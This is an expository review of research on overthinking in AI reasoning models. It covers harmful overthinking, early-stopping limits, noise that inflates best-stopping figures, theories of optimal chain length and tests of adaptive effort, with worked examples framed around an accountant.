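A truncated chain is identical to the full chain up to the cut, including any bad start. The answers at successive cuts show how the model's answer changes as it reasons.

Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, used this procedure to distinguish two kinds of overthinking. Both begin at the first cut where the model gives the correct answer. If the model keeps reasoning and its final answer is still correct, the overthinking is verbose and the extra reasoning is wasted; if the final answer is wrong, the overthinking is harmful. In one of their harmful examples, a model counting bricks in a picture had the right answer, six, but then claimed that two bricks were missing on the right side and ended with five.

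They tested five models on six benchmarks that combine pictures and text. On AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, 3.9% to 7.8% of answers showed harmful overthinking, depending on the model. The rates were higher on most of the mathematical benchmarks, reaching 23.3% for one model on MathVision. They also tested two models on text alone, using GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, and AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students.

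| Model and test | No reasoning | Full chain | Stopped at first correct answer | Harmful overthinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 37.0% | 55.8% | 77.9% | 22.1% |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 25.0% | 58.3% | 91.7% | 33.3% |
| InternS1, GPQA | 37.3% | 64.4% | 84.7% | 20.3% |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 11.1% | 38.9% | 72.2% | 33.3% |

The last column is the difference between the two before it, apart from rounding. Stopping at the first correct answer would make every chain that was ever right a success, so the gain from perfect stopping and the rate of harm measure the same thing.

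On the picture benchmarks, harmful overthinking was also more common on questions with free answers (a rate of 0.24) than on multiple-choice questions (0.11). Caldarella and colleagues take this as evidence that the early correct answers were not lucky guesses, since guessing correctly is easier with a short list of options. The argument has some force, but the two groups also contained different questions, so format may not be the only cause of the difference.

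Stopping early might seem the obvious cure. They tried a rule that ends the reasoning once the answer has stayed the same for a set number of steps:

| Stopping rule | Accuracy | Average steps | Harmful overthinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full chain | 66.5% | 17.2 | 10.1% |
| Same answer for five steps | 64.3% | 8.9 | 18.4% |
| Same answer for two steps | 63.2% | 5.1 | 14.1% |

The rule, which stops a chain once its answer is stable, removed up to 70% of the steps and lowered accuracy by about three points. It cut much of the waste but did not reduce the harm. A chain can reach the right answer, lose it, and later recover it, so the rule may stop the chain while its answer is wrong.

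The reported rise in harm is doubtful, however. Adding accuracy and harm gives the share of chains that reached a correct answer at any point, which is 76.6% for the full chains and 82.7% under the five-step rule. Cutting a chain short can't add correct answers to it, so these figures can't describe the same chains measured in the same way. It is safer to conclude only that early stopping did not reduce the harm.

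### A larger study, and one chain by hand

In a much larger study, *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2026), six open models answered 963 questions 16 times each. The researchers cut every reasoning chain about every 256 tokens and had the model answer 16 times at each cut. They could therefore score each cut from 0 to 16 correct answers, whereas Caldarella and colleagues recorded only right or wrong.

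They call the earliest cut with the highest accuracy the reference point, and derive two measures from it:

overthinking ratio = 1 − (tokens up to the reference point ÷ tokens in the full chain)

accuracy degradation = accuracy at the reference point − accuracy at the end

Suppose the accountant asks her model for the correct total of a long claim, and it writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning. She cuts the chain every 400 tokens.

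| Tokens kept | 0 | 400 | 800 | 1,200 | 1,600 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 16 | 2 | 9 | 15 | 15 | 13 | 12 |

The chain first reaches its highest accuracy, 15 out of 16, at 800 tokens, so that is the reference point, even though accuracy is the same at 1,200. The overthinking ratio is 1 − 800/2,000, or 60%. The accuracy degradation is 15/16 − 12/16, or 18.75 percentage points. On these figures, the model needed the first 800 tokens, gained no accuracy from the next 400, and became less accurate over the last 800.

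These are the averages that Guan and colleagues found across the six models, where LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems:

| Benchmark | Accuracy with full reasoning | Overthinking ratio | Accuracy degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 94.6% | 78.8% | 1.83 points |
| AIME | 67.2% | 57.2% | 4.88 points |
| LiveCodeBench | 62.1% | 59.9% | 12.42 points |
| GPQA | 63.2% | 61.4% | 16.98 points |
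| Average | 71.8% | 64.3% | 9.03 points |

On average, 64.3% of a chain came after its best point, and the model was 9.03 points less accurate at the end than at that point. The share after the best point was largest on MATH, where accuracy fell least, and smaller on GPQA, where accuracy fell far more. So the length of a chain is a poor guide to whether the end of it lowered accuracy.

Full reasoning still roughly doubled average accuracy, which was only 36.3% when the researchers cut the chains at zero tokens. Most of the later steps left accuracy unchanged, but among those that did change it, losses became more common relative to gains. Two chains from the same model on the same question differed by an average of 20 points in their overthinking ratio, so no single length would have suited every chain.

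### Three ways of deciding when to stop

Guan and colleagues used the same measurements to calculate the most that three kinds of stopping strategy could achieve. Routing decides whether the model should reason at all on each question. A fixed budget sets a token limit for each question. Early exit decides where to stop each chain. For each strategy, they used the answer key to make the best possible choices. Full reasoning scored 72.3% on this measurement.

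| Strategy | Highest possible accuracy | Share of the full token budget needed to match full reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | about 73% | 71.4% |
| Fixed budgets | about 76% | 35.0% |
| Early exit | about 81% | 14.2% |

The order of the three methods follows from their definitions. Fixed budgets can reproduce any routing decision, because a budget can be zero or unlimited, and early exit can reproduce any fixed budget. Only the sizes of the gaps had to be measured. The gap between fixed budgets and early exit is large because the best stopping point varies widely between reasoning chains.

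Cutting reasoning to 14.2%, a reduction of about six sevenths, depends on knowing the answers. With the answer key, a strategy can give up immediately on every question that the model would never get right, and spend the tokens elsewhere. The researchers tested one published method of each of the three kinds, and each fell short of the limit for its kind. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared ten practical methods on five models and eight benchmarks. None was consistently the best, and they performed particularly poorly on programming and factual questions.

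### Why best-stopping figures are too high

The figures for perfect stopping exceed what anyone could attain, partly because they rely on the answer key and partly because they count lucky guesses. Suppose a model picks at random among four options at each of five cuts, the last of which is its final answer. Its final answer is right 25% of the time, but the chance that at least one of its five guesses is right is 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76%. A researcher who stopped each chain at its first correct answer would report 76% accuracy and harmful overthinking in 51% of cases, although the model never knew any of the answers.

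Real models repeat themselves far more than this, so the effect is smaller in practice. Caldarella and colleagues found a multiple-choice rate of 0.11, well below what pure guessing would produce. But they recorded only one answer at each cut, and a single lucky answer counted as reaching the solution.

Recording 16 answers at each cut, as Guan and colleagues did, makes a single lucky guess less important. It doesn't remove the problem, because they then pick the cut with the highest score, and the highest of several noisy scores is usually too high. A small case shows how this works. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 50% at two cuts, and we record two answers at each:

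- Both cuts score 0 out of 2 with probability 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16.
- At least one cut scores 2 out of 2 with probability 1 − 3/4 × 3/4 = 7/16.
- In the remaining 8/16 of cases, the higher score is 1 out of 2.

The higher score averages 7/16 × 100% + 8/16 × 50%, or 68.75%, while the score at the last cut averages 50%. The model therefore appears to lose almost 19 points by continuing to reason, even though its underlying accuracy has not changed. More answers per cut reduce the noise, but more cuts raise the highest score expected by chance. With ten cuts and 16 answers at each, the apparent loss is again about 19 points.

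A question that the model always gets right or always gets wrong produces no such error, so the inflation is concentrated on questions where the model is unsure. Part of the difference between GPQA and MATH, where the models were right about 95% of the time, may therefore come from the measurement.

The overthinking ratio has a similar weakness. If a chain never yields a correct answer, all its cuts tie at zero. The tie goes to the earliest cut, which is at the start, so all of the chain's reasoning counts as overthinking. The 64.3% therefore includes reasoning from failed attempts as well as unnecessary reasoning.

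Guan and colleagues checked how much their results depend on the number of answers at each cut:

| Answers per cut | Overthinking ratio | Accuracy degradation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 74.7% | 11.07 points |
| 8 | 69.1% | 9.87 points |
| 12 | 66.2% | 9.34 points |
| 16 | 64.3% | 9.03 points |

Both measures were still falling at 16 answers, so the true values are probably lower. Noise of this kind shrinks with the square root of the number of answers, and the figures for accuracy degradation fit that pattern closely. If the pattern continued, the loss would fall to about 7 points with unlimited answers. This rough extrapolation suggests that noise accounts for only some of the measured harm. In the random cuts by Nguyen and colleagues, answers switched between right and wrong more often than their model of random variation predicted, which also suggests that noise is not the full explanation.

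As a different check, Caldarella and colleagues repeated their analysis for one model on MathVision with three random seeds, two wordings of the phrase that ends the reasoning, and two programs for extracting the answer. Each question first became solvable at much the same point throughout, though the wording made some difference. This shows that the measurement is repeatable, but it doesn't rule out luck, since a question that is easy to guess will tend to be guessed early every time.

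Cutting a chain short may also fail to stop the reasoning. *OS-Pruner* (2026) reports that when researchers ended chains very early and let the models write freely, some models reasoned in the answer instead. Guan and colleagues allowed up to 4,096 tokens for each answer, more than the average MATH chain of 3,678 tokens, and did not count answer tokens as reasoning. Some of the reasoning that looks unnecessary may therefore have moved into the answer.

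An overseer can use cross-validation to avoid choosing a cut that scores well by chance. *Does More Thinking Pay Off?* (2026) used a simpler safeguard. It removed a fixed half of each chain, so choosing the cut didn't require an answer key. On two sets of programming tasks, this made no significant difference to accuracy. When the models answered again from the complete chains as a control, the results differed from the original ones by at most 0.6 points. The missing half was therefore unnecessary on those tasks.

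### Continuing from a correct answer

Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, tested for harm more directly by measuring how often a model that has the right answer later loses it. They used a small DeepSeek model on MATH problems, forced an answer every 512 tokens, and took the first point within the first 2,048 tokens at which the answer was correct. They selected these points in 379 chains without looking at how the chains ended, then let the model continue four times from each point.

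The continuations lost only 3.6 percentage points of accuracy on average. At 348 of the 379 points, all four continuations kept the right answer, and most of the losses came from a few problems. Some of the 379 answers may have been lucky guesses, in which case the loss of real solutions was even smaller.

Zhou and colleagues also explain why other studies have found accuracy falling as reasoning gets longer. Researchers often plot the accuracy of the chains still running after 2,000 tokens, 3,000 tokens and so on. Easy problems finish early, so the later points on the curve contain mostly hard ones. For the small model on the harder MATH problems, accuracy among unfinished chains fell by 8.3 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. When Zhou and colleagues followed the same chains over time, accuracy rose by 8.5 points, but the loss of successful chains from the unfinished group lowered that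 group's accuracy by 16.8 points.

Zhou and colleagues found that using the answer key to stop each chain at its best point would have raised accuracy by 1.8 points for the small model and 2.5 for a larger one. None of the 44 practical settings they tried on the small model improved accuracy while saving tokens. These results are consistent with the 1.83 points that Guan and colleagues found on MATH. But Zhou and colleagues tested only mathematics, so we don't know whether the much larger loss on GPQA would still appear under the same test.

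They also showed that a forced answer can be misleading. At 90 of the points, they inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning that described a supposed error and gave a wrong answer. Answers forced immediately afterwards were correct only 32.2% of the time, but when they let the model continue, it was correct 93.6% of the time, almost as often as without the insertion. So when the forced answer is correct at one cut and wrong at the next, the error may be temporary, and stopping there would prevent the model from correcting it.

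For any point in a chain, the quantity an overseer needs is a difference:

gain from continuing = chance that the final answer is right − chance that an answer given now is right

Deciding whether to continue a chain of reasoning requires comparing the expected accuracy of its final answer with the accuracy of an answer given now. Suppose two chains each have a 50% chance of ending in a correct answer. If an answer given now would be right 75% of the time in the first and 25% in the second, the model should stop the first chain and continue the second. The value of computation for the rest of a chain is the expected gain in accuracy from continuing, minus a penalty for the remaining tokens.

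The accountant can measure this difference only if she can cut a chain and resume it, which many providers don't allow. Otherwise, she can run the same past claims at two effort settings and compare the verdicts. She should also run the lower setting a second time, because some verdicts will change by chance. Suppose that on 200 claims, higher effort corrects 14 verdicts and spoils 4, while the second run at lower effort corrects 3 and spoils 3. Then the 4 spoiled verdicts are about what chance would produce, and most of the 14 corrections are probably due to the extra effort.

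## Predicting which tasks gain from longer reasoning and which lose

The accountant can compare two effort settings on 200 old claims, but she can't repeat that for every new job she gives the model. She would save time if she could tell from the task itself whether a longer chain of thought is likely to help. Researchers have proposed several theories about this, but they disagree about what goes wrong in long chains.

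Longer reasoning here means more steps or tokens in a single chain. Running many chains and taking a vote also uses more computation, but *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) points out that the two methods fail in different ways, so a result for one may not hold for the other.

### Why accuracy can rise and then fall

A long sum is easier in pieces, but each piece is another chance to copy a figure wrongly or lose the place. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When More is Less*, turned this trade-off into a formula:

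accuracy = α × [(1 − T/C) × (1 − T/(N × M))]^N

T is the number of operations the task needs, and N is the number of steps in the chain. M is the number of operations the model can handle in one step, C is the largest task its training prepared it for, and α is a constant. The model may set up a step wrongly, with probability T/C regardless of the number of steps. If it sets the step up correctly, it may still get the answer wrong, with probability T/(N × M), which shrinks as the steps get smaller. The formula raises the probability that a step succeeds to the power N because every step has to succeed.

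To see the shape of the curve, we can set α to 1, fix the chance of setting up a step correctly at 98%, and write d for T/M, the difficulty of the task relative to the model's ability:

accuracy = [0.98 × (1 − d/N)]^N

| Steps (N) | d = 0.25 | d = 0.5 | d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.5% | 49.0% | 0% |
| 2 | 73.5% | 54.0% | 24.0% |
| 3 | 72.5% | 54.5% | 27.9% |
| 6 | 68.6% | 52.6% | 29.7% |
| 16 | 56.3% | 43.6% | 25.8% |

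When d is 0.5, a model that does everything in one step gets the answer wrong half the time. With three steps, each step has a one in six chance of giving a wrong answer, and accuracy peaks at 54.5%. With 16 steps, that chance falls to about 3%, but the model runs the 2% risk of a set-up error 16 times. Without set-up errors, accuracy would keep rising towards 61% as steps were added, so these errors cause the whole decline after three steps.

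The best number of steps is two (narrowly) when d is 0.25, three when it is 0.5 and six when it is 1. A more capable model has a lower d and needs fewer steps, while a harder task has a higher d and needs more. The simplified version overstates how many more steps a harder task needs, because in the original formula a larger T also makes set-up errors more likely. If doubling d from 0.5 to 1 also doubles the set-up error to 4%, the best number of steps rises from three to four instead of six.

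Wu and colleagues tested the idea on small models trained to do addition, controlling how many additions went into each step. On sums with 24 additions, the models were right 96% of the time with five steps, 89% with 12 and 68% with 24. Since the researchers set the number of steps, the decline can't be due to harder problems getting longer answers. They also found that the best length on difficult MATH problems fell from 14 steps for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters to four for one with 72 billion. That result is less secure because it rests on 30 questions per model, and each best length was chosen by taking the highest of several noisy scores.

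The formula's strongest assumption is that one wrong step makes the final answer wrong. Reasoning models often detect their mistakes, and when Zhou and colleagues inserted errors into a model's reasoning, it usually recovered. Some steps that the formula treats only as chances for error are checks that correct earlier mistakes, so accuracy in real models may start to fall later, and fall more gradually, than in the table. Separate evidence supports the rising part of the curve. *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) reports that a model solves a given question only if its chain is longer than some threshold, and that how the model shortens its reasoning matters much less than the resulting length.

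### Whether errors become more likely along the chain

In the formula above, the last step is no riskier than the first, but *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) holds that later steps are riskier. A language model retrieves earlier information through attention, which gives every earlier token a weight. The paper argues that these weights spread out as the chain grows, so the model reads the current state of the problem less reliably. By the paper's calculation, attention has far more total capacity than the tasks require, so it attributes the unreliability to too little information getting through at each step.

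Their main test was a puzzle in which a model puts up to 16 items in a given order by swapping neighbours. GPT-4o solved 78% of the puzzles that needed ten swaps and 34% of those that needed 30. The curve they fitted to its results is:

chance of an error at step i = 0.02 + 0.001 × i

With a constant 2% error per step, accuracy at 30 steps would be about 55%. The deterministic horizon is the number of steps at which accuracy falls to 50%. It was 22 for GPT-4o and between 19 and 31 for the twelve models tested. If an overseer needs 95% accuracy, the same formula gives GPT-4o a horizon of between two and three steps.

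Guo and colleagues offer a test to distinguish their explanation from a rival one, that models do badly mainly because they favour the wrong length. The figures are accuracy gains in percentage points.

| Intervention | If models favour the wrong length | If attention is the limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a model on solutions of the best length | at least 5 | less than 3 | 0.9 |
| Encourage longer reasoning in the prompt | more than 10 | less than 2 | 0.8 |

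The results favour the attention explanation, but the test is less decisive than it looks. Guo and colleagues worked out the rival explanation's predictions themselves, and acknowledge that Wu and colleagues never made them. The formula in *When More is Less* doesn't imply them either, because it allows for many errors even at the best length. In the simplified version with d = 1, cutting a chain from 16 steps to the ideal six gains only about four points. The training experiment also used only one model, with 8 billion parameters. Telling models the right number of swaps raised accuracy by 5.7 points on average, above the threshold the researchers had set for the rival explanation.

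The shape of the decline is better evidence. On 5,000 puzzles, an error rate that grows with depth fitted GPT-4o's results significantly better than a constant one. But this doesn't show that attention is the cause. The researchers estimate that the spreading they measured explains about 11% of the growth in errors, and they attribute the rest to a quantity they did not measure. They accept that both mechanisms probably contribute.

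The two explanations lead to much the same advice for the accountant. If a task needs a long sequence of exact steps and one mistake makes the answer wrong, extra reasoning soon stops helping and a program does better. On puzzles that needed more than 20 swaps, the twelve models scored 17% to 42% by reasoning and 76% to 94% when they could call a solver.

### Counting options or counting steps

Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, start from the number of possible answers. They treat a chain of thought as a series of choices, and show that the error in one choice grows as a power of the number of options. In the simplest case, the error is proportional to that number. Suppose a question has 81 possible answers and each option adds one unit of error:

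- One choice among 81 options: 81 units.
- Two choices among 9: 18 units.
- Four choices among 3: 12 units.
- Eight steps to reach the same 81 answers, so that each step settles only half as much: about 14 units.

Splitting a question into steps helps until each step has about 2.7 options. Splitting further removes too little uncertainty to make up for the errors that the extra steps add. If the steps already have fewer options than this, longer reasoning only does harm.

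This theory agrees with Wu and colleagues that a best length exists and that it is shorter for more capable models. But in this theory, the best length depends on the number of possible answers rather than the number of operations in the solution. Nadgir and colleagues used different prompts to vary how long real models reasoned and found that error was lowest at intermediate lengths, though they say this result isn't conclusive. No clear best length appeared on the hardest competition problems.

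Expense claims don't fit the theory neatly, because there are only two possible verdicts, approve or send back, yet the right one may depend on a sum of 30 items. In *Critical Thinking*, Lee, Rush and Vafa (2025) separated two kinds of complexity, the number of states a solver must distinguish and the number of steps it must take. Checking whether a string of zeros and ones contains an even number of ones, for example, involves only two states, "even" and "odd", but the solver must update the state at every digit. Lee and colleagues varied both numbers in ten tasks, such as tracking objects through a series of swaps, and found the reasoning length at which each model was most accurate. On average, the best length had a correlation of 0.80 with the number of steps and only 0.23 with the number of states.

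The low figure does not refute Nadgir and colleagues' theory, because states are not quite the same as answers and the theory predicts that the best length grows only slowly with the number of answers. The high figure is harder for the theory to explain. The high figure is also useful to an overseer, because the accountant can count the items on a claim before the model starts. When Lee and colleagues predicted the best length from the two features and threw away answers of other lengths, accuracy rose by up to about four points.

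### Tasks on which longer reasoning does worse

The theories so far concern tasks in which every step is relevant. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which models do worse the longer they reason, and tested nine models from 2025. In one set of experiments, they asked for different amounts of reasoning. In the other, they let each model answer every question five times and ranked the answers by length. A bad start could make an answer both longer and wrong, so the first set deserves more weight.

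**Counting with distractions.** In a typical question, you have an apple and an orange, and you are asked how many fruits you have after reading some irrelevant probabilities or computer code. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time when it reasoned little or not at all. With long reasoning, its accuracy dropped to 85–90% with the irrelevant mathematics and to about 80% with the code. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% on questions with five distractions, but only in the ranking by length, so some of that drop may reflect bad starts. OpenAI's o3 was more stable, and its accuracy on questions with code improved as it reasoned more.

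In their reasoning, the models tried to use everything in the prompt, sometimes considering the simple answer and then going back to the distractions. Familiar wording also affected their reasoning. One question describes the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, as in a famous puzzle, and then asks how many rooms there are. Models treated it as the puzzle and tried to apply the same mathematics. Adding more distractions made o3 more accurate on such questions, apparently because they hid the resemblance.

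Predicting grades is the task most relevant to the dispute about heuristics. Gema and colleagues gave models data on the habits of 500 students from a public dataset, such as hours of study, hours of sleep and level of stress, and asked for each student's grade on a scale from 0 to 10. Hours of study were the best cue, with a 0.73 correlation with the real grades. Without reasoning, Claude Opus 4 gave slightly too much weight to other cues. As it reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study and more on sleep and stress, and became less accurate.

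One likely reason is that it is easy to write a convincing paragraph about how tiredness or stress affects exam results, and a longer chain of reasoning has room for more such paragraphs. The prompt gave no information about how much these factors mattered for these students, so the model could judge them only by how plausible they seemed.

Gema and colleagues checked which cues the predictions followed as well as how long the reasoning was, so their results are good evidence that a model can be more accurate with less reasoning because it relies on a better cue. But correlations can't fully separate cues that vary together, as study and sleep may well do. Sleep and stress could also still improve predictions if a method had enough data to give them appropriately small weights, as the Bayesian reply to Gigerenzer would recommend.

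Every model's predictions improved when the prompt included 8 or 16 other students with their grades. With 16 examples, Claude Opus 4's predictions tracked hours of study much more closely, however long it reasoned. The models often looked for the students most similar to the new one and used their grades as a guide, much like the nearest-neighbour method that competed with take-the-best. The examples removed most of the harm without shortening the reasoning.

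Without examples, the decline was consistent in Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini with set amounts of reasoning, but Qwen3-32B improved and several other models showed no clear trend. The accountant should still expect a similar decline if she asks a model which employees will overstate their expenses. The model may start with missing receipts, the best cue she has, then move on to job titles and travel habits as it reasons. Past claims with known outcomes would let it check those ideas.

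**Constraint puzzles.** In a zebra puzzle, the solver uses a list of clues to work out facts such as who lives in which house and has which job. Gema and colleagues tested models on 200 of these, with grids from 5 × 5 to 8 × 8. They estimate that the largest takes about 6,400 tokens to solve if nothing goes wrong, and they allowed the models 16,000. When they ranked answers by length, longer answers were less accurate for all three models they describe in detail. In the shortest answers, the models worked through the clues in order, while in the longest they tried one arrangement after another and kept questioning deductions they had already made. The pattern was much less regular when the researchers set the amount of reasoning. As that amount increased, Claude Opus 4's accuracy rose, fell and rose again, and o3 improved on the largest grids, which had no distracting clues. The evidence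 that length itself does harm on these puzzles is therefore weak.

The models showed no such decline on ordinary arithmetic. They remained accurate with long reasoning on four standard sets of word problems, including one that adds irrelevant sentences. Longer reasoning may be riskier in harder mathematics. *Towards Thinking-Optimal Scaling of Test-Time Compute for LLM Reasoning* reports that it can lower accuracy in some areas. But nothing here suggests that longer reasoning will make the accountant's model worse at adding up a claim.

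### Where longer reasoning helps and where it adds little

Recent models still gain a great deal from reasoning on tasks with many dependent steps. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that people find easy, in groups of four close variants. A model earns full credit for a group only if it answers all four variants correctly on each of four tries. On mathematical and rule-following questions, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 55.1% at low reasoning effort and 97.5% at high effort.

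The strict scoring magnifies this gain because a model needs 16 right answers in a row. A model that got each answer right 96% of the time would score only about 52% if its errors were independent. Still, the difference between 96% and nearly 100% matters to a company that processes thousands of claims. On the whole test, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 8.0% with no reasoning and 44.7% at high effort. Low effort produced 78% of that improvement.

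Longer reasoning also helps with competition mathematics. *The Reasoning Tax* found clear gains on AIME problems even at very high effort, and *When2Think* (2026) reports that two methods of shortening reasoning lowered a model's score on the 2024 competition by 10.0 and 1.3 points. Across eight reasoning tests, more effort raised DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's average from 67.1% to 76.3% but used about 2.5 times as many tokens, according to DeepSeek figures quoted in *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design.

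Longer reasoning helps much less with questions about pictures when the difficulty lies in seeing. On the visual questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, such as how many coffee mugs in the foreground have no steam rising from them, raising Gemini 4 Carbon's effort from low to high improved its score only from 66.8% to 69.9%. Kelly and colleagues had another model classify the wrong answers from all 18 models they tested, and it attributed 73% of them to errors of perception. A model that has miscounted the mugs can reason carefully and still be wrong. Longer reasoning may even make perception errors worse. *CaveBench* gives one possible explanation for the losses on its physics questions, which is that a model making more effort uses more details of an image and may then misread them. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) also suggests that step-by-step prompts help more with reasoning about what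 a picture contains than with reading it, though it didn't test this directly.

Longer reasoning can help a lot even when the question includes a picture. *TuringSpace* (2026) tested models on interactive spatial puzzles like those websites use to block bots. From the lowest to the highest reasoning effort, Claude Sonnet 5.5's score rose from 29.6% to 74.4% and GPT-6 Astra's from 67.2% to 83.2%. The model has to act on what it sees in these puzzles, so it can use the extra reasoning to plan.

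Reasoning also can't supply a fact the model never learned. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that more reasoning does not reliably improve factual accuracy. *The Reasoning Tax* found that very high effort added almost nothing on MMLU-Pro, a test that relies heavily on recall. Models also have little to gain on tasks they already do almost perfectly. On operations with individual letters, such as checking whether a word is a palindrome, *SyntaxBench* (2026) found that reasoning made almost no difference to one model and slightly hurt another.

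Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, used three theory-of-mind tests, which contain questions about what other people believe. The hardest, HiToM, has questions such as where Emma thinks Owen thinks a pumpkin is, with up to four levels of belief. o3's score on HiToM fell from 83.8% at its lowest effort setting to 69.3% at its highest. On the two easier tests, effort made almost no difference.

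Some reasoning still helped on HiToM. Qwen3-8B scored 55.8% with its reasoning mode off, 48.1% with it on, and 70.6% when Gong and colleagues stopped the reasoning at 1,500 tokens and made the model answer. However, they had capped output at 2,048 tokens for every model that allowed a cap. DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers on HiToM were mostly 8,000 to 10,000 characters long, roughly the length of 2,048 tokens. Some of the apparent harm may therefore come from models reaching the limit before they could answer.

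The multiple-choice format also hurt performance. Removing the answer options from HiToM raised DeepSeek-R1's score from 54.9% to 69.1%, although the model could no longer guess from a list. With the options present, it often looked for reasons to justify one of them instead of following the story, and a long chain of thought gave it more room to use this shortcut.

All these findings depend on the model as well as the task. On *Humanity's First Exam* as a whole, GPT-6.2 Astra scored more than 18 points lower at low effort than at its highest setting, but Gemini 4 Neon did about equally well at both. The accountant can therefore use the table below to choose which effort settings to test first.

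| Feature of the task | Example from her work | Expected effect of longer reasoning | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several dependent steps | Adding up a claim with 15 items | Gain, up to a point | Wu and colleagues; Lee and colleagues; Kelly and colleagues |
| A very long run of exact steps | Keeping a running balance for a year | Gain, then loss; a program does better | Guo and colleagues |
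| The model is nearly always right already | Checking that a date is in March | None, or a slight loss | *SyntaxBench* |
| A detail in an image is hard to read | Making out a faded receipt | Little | Kelly and colleagues |
| The model lacks a fact | Recalling an exchange rate from last week | Little | Hu and colleagues |
| A simple question among irrelevant details | Counting the receipts listed in a rambling email | Loss in some models | Gema and colleagues |
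| Prediction from weak cues without examples | Guessing who will overstate expenses | Loss in some models; examples reduce it | Gema and colleagues |
| Beliefs about other people's beliefs | Working out what a manager thought an employee knew | Gain from moderate reasoning, possible loss from more | Gong and colleagues |
| No answer is available | Judging a hotel bill that is missing | Loss, if the model stops admitting that it can't tell | Bogdan |

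## Testing whether a model fits its effort to the problem

With these predictions, the accountant can choose an effort setting for each job. She would rather have a model that adjusts its own effort, giving a single taxi receipt a quick check but adding up every item in a 15-item claim. She may already have one, since OpenAI states that its models use fewer tokens on simpler tasks. But a short chain of thought on a simple claim doesn't prove that the model adjusts its effort, because a model that skims every claim would also produce one, and its shortcut would suit the simple claims only by accident.

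### What adaptation would look like

If a model followed the value-of-computation rule, its effort would change with anything that affects the expected benefit of more reasoning or its cost. The accountant can look for such changes by submitting pairs of claims that differ in one respect:

| What differs | First claim | Second claim | What an adaptive model does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 3 items | 15 items | Works longer on the second |
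| Prospect of success | All bills attached | Hotel bill missing | Stops sooner on the second |
| Stakes | Amounts in yen | The same figures in dollars | Checks the second more carefully |
| Cost | No limit on tokens | 20 claims share a small budget | Works less on the second, unless a lot of money is at risk |

The third pair uses the same figures in both claims, so the arithmetic is equally hard and only the money at risk differs.

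A harder claim deserves more work as long as the model has a fair chance of settling it, but very little once that chance is gone. A model that simply writes more whenever a problem is harder would put in suitable effort on hard problems it can settle, but too much on those it has little chance of settling.

### Changing the method as the problem grows

Some models change their method as well as the length of their reasoning. In *Are More Tokens Rational?*, Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) gave four models 3,000 problems that amount to finding which two of several switches control a lamp. Each problem lists the position of every switch and whether the lamp was lit in a series of trials, and gives the rule, for instance that the lamp is lit only when both of the right switches are on.

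One way to solve such a problem is to check each pair of switches against all the trials. The other is to go through the trials and eliminate the pairs that each one rules out. Suppose there are 16 switches, which make 120 pairs, and the lamp is lit in a trial with eight switches on. Both of the right switches must be among those eight, so this trial alone leaves only 28 possible pairs. With three switches there are only three pairs, so testing each one is easy.

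The models mostly tested pairs when there were three switches and moved towards elimination as the number rose to 16. This was true of two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and a Qwen3 model, and of their non-reasoning counterparts. Under the XOR rule, where the lamp is lit when exactly one of the two switches is on, and under its opposite, the shift was weaker in the DeepSeek models and almost absent in the Qwen models.

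Hu and colleagues explain the exception by saying that single trials rule out little under XOR, so elimination isn't worth the memory it takes. The arithmetic doesn't quite support this. With eight of 16 switches on, a trial under XOR leaves 64 pairs if the lamp is lit and 56 if it is dark, so it removes about half either way. Under the "both on" rule, a dark trial still leaves 92 pairs, and dark trials are more common. The difference more likely lies in how much the solver has to remember. After a lit trial under the "both on" rule, the solver can exclude eight switches and remember only the other eight. Under XOR, every switch still belongs to some surviving pair, so the solver has to keep track of dozens of pairs. Testing pairs one by one may therefore still be sensible.

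The researchers conclude that resource rationality emerges when models reason at length, even without a reward for saving computation, but their evidence is too weak to support this. When they predicted the method from the number of pairs and the number of trials, the pseudo R-squared was 0.16, on a scale from 0 (no better than using the overall average) to 1 (perfect). The size of the problem clearly influenced the method, but often wasn't enough to predict it. Mislabelling may account for some of this, since another language model sorted the chains of thought by method and correctly labelled 86% of a sample of 100 that people had also labelled.

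A more basic problem is that the prompt mentioned no penalty for longer reasoning, and the researchers did not make a model solve the same problem both ways to see which took fewer tokens. The models may have switched to elimination because people who write about large logic puzzles usually recommend it. That switch would still be useful to an overseer, but the test should rule out the possibility that the models are copying a habit that happens to suit the problem. Hu and colleagues also acknowledge that the length of the reasoning may reflect the limits of a model's attention rather than a decision about resources.

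### Longer reasoning on problems that take people longer

A larger body of evidence concerns only how much models write. In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025), Andrea Gregor de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues gave people and reasoning models the same problems, then timed the people and counted the models' tokens. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, models wrote more on the problems that took people longer. Of the seven kinds of problem, arithmetic was the least demanding for both people and models, and puzzles with coloured grids were the most demanding.

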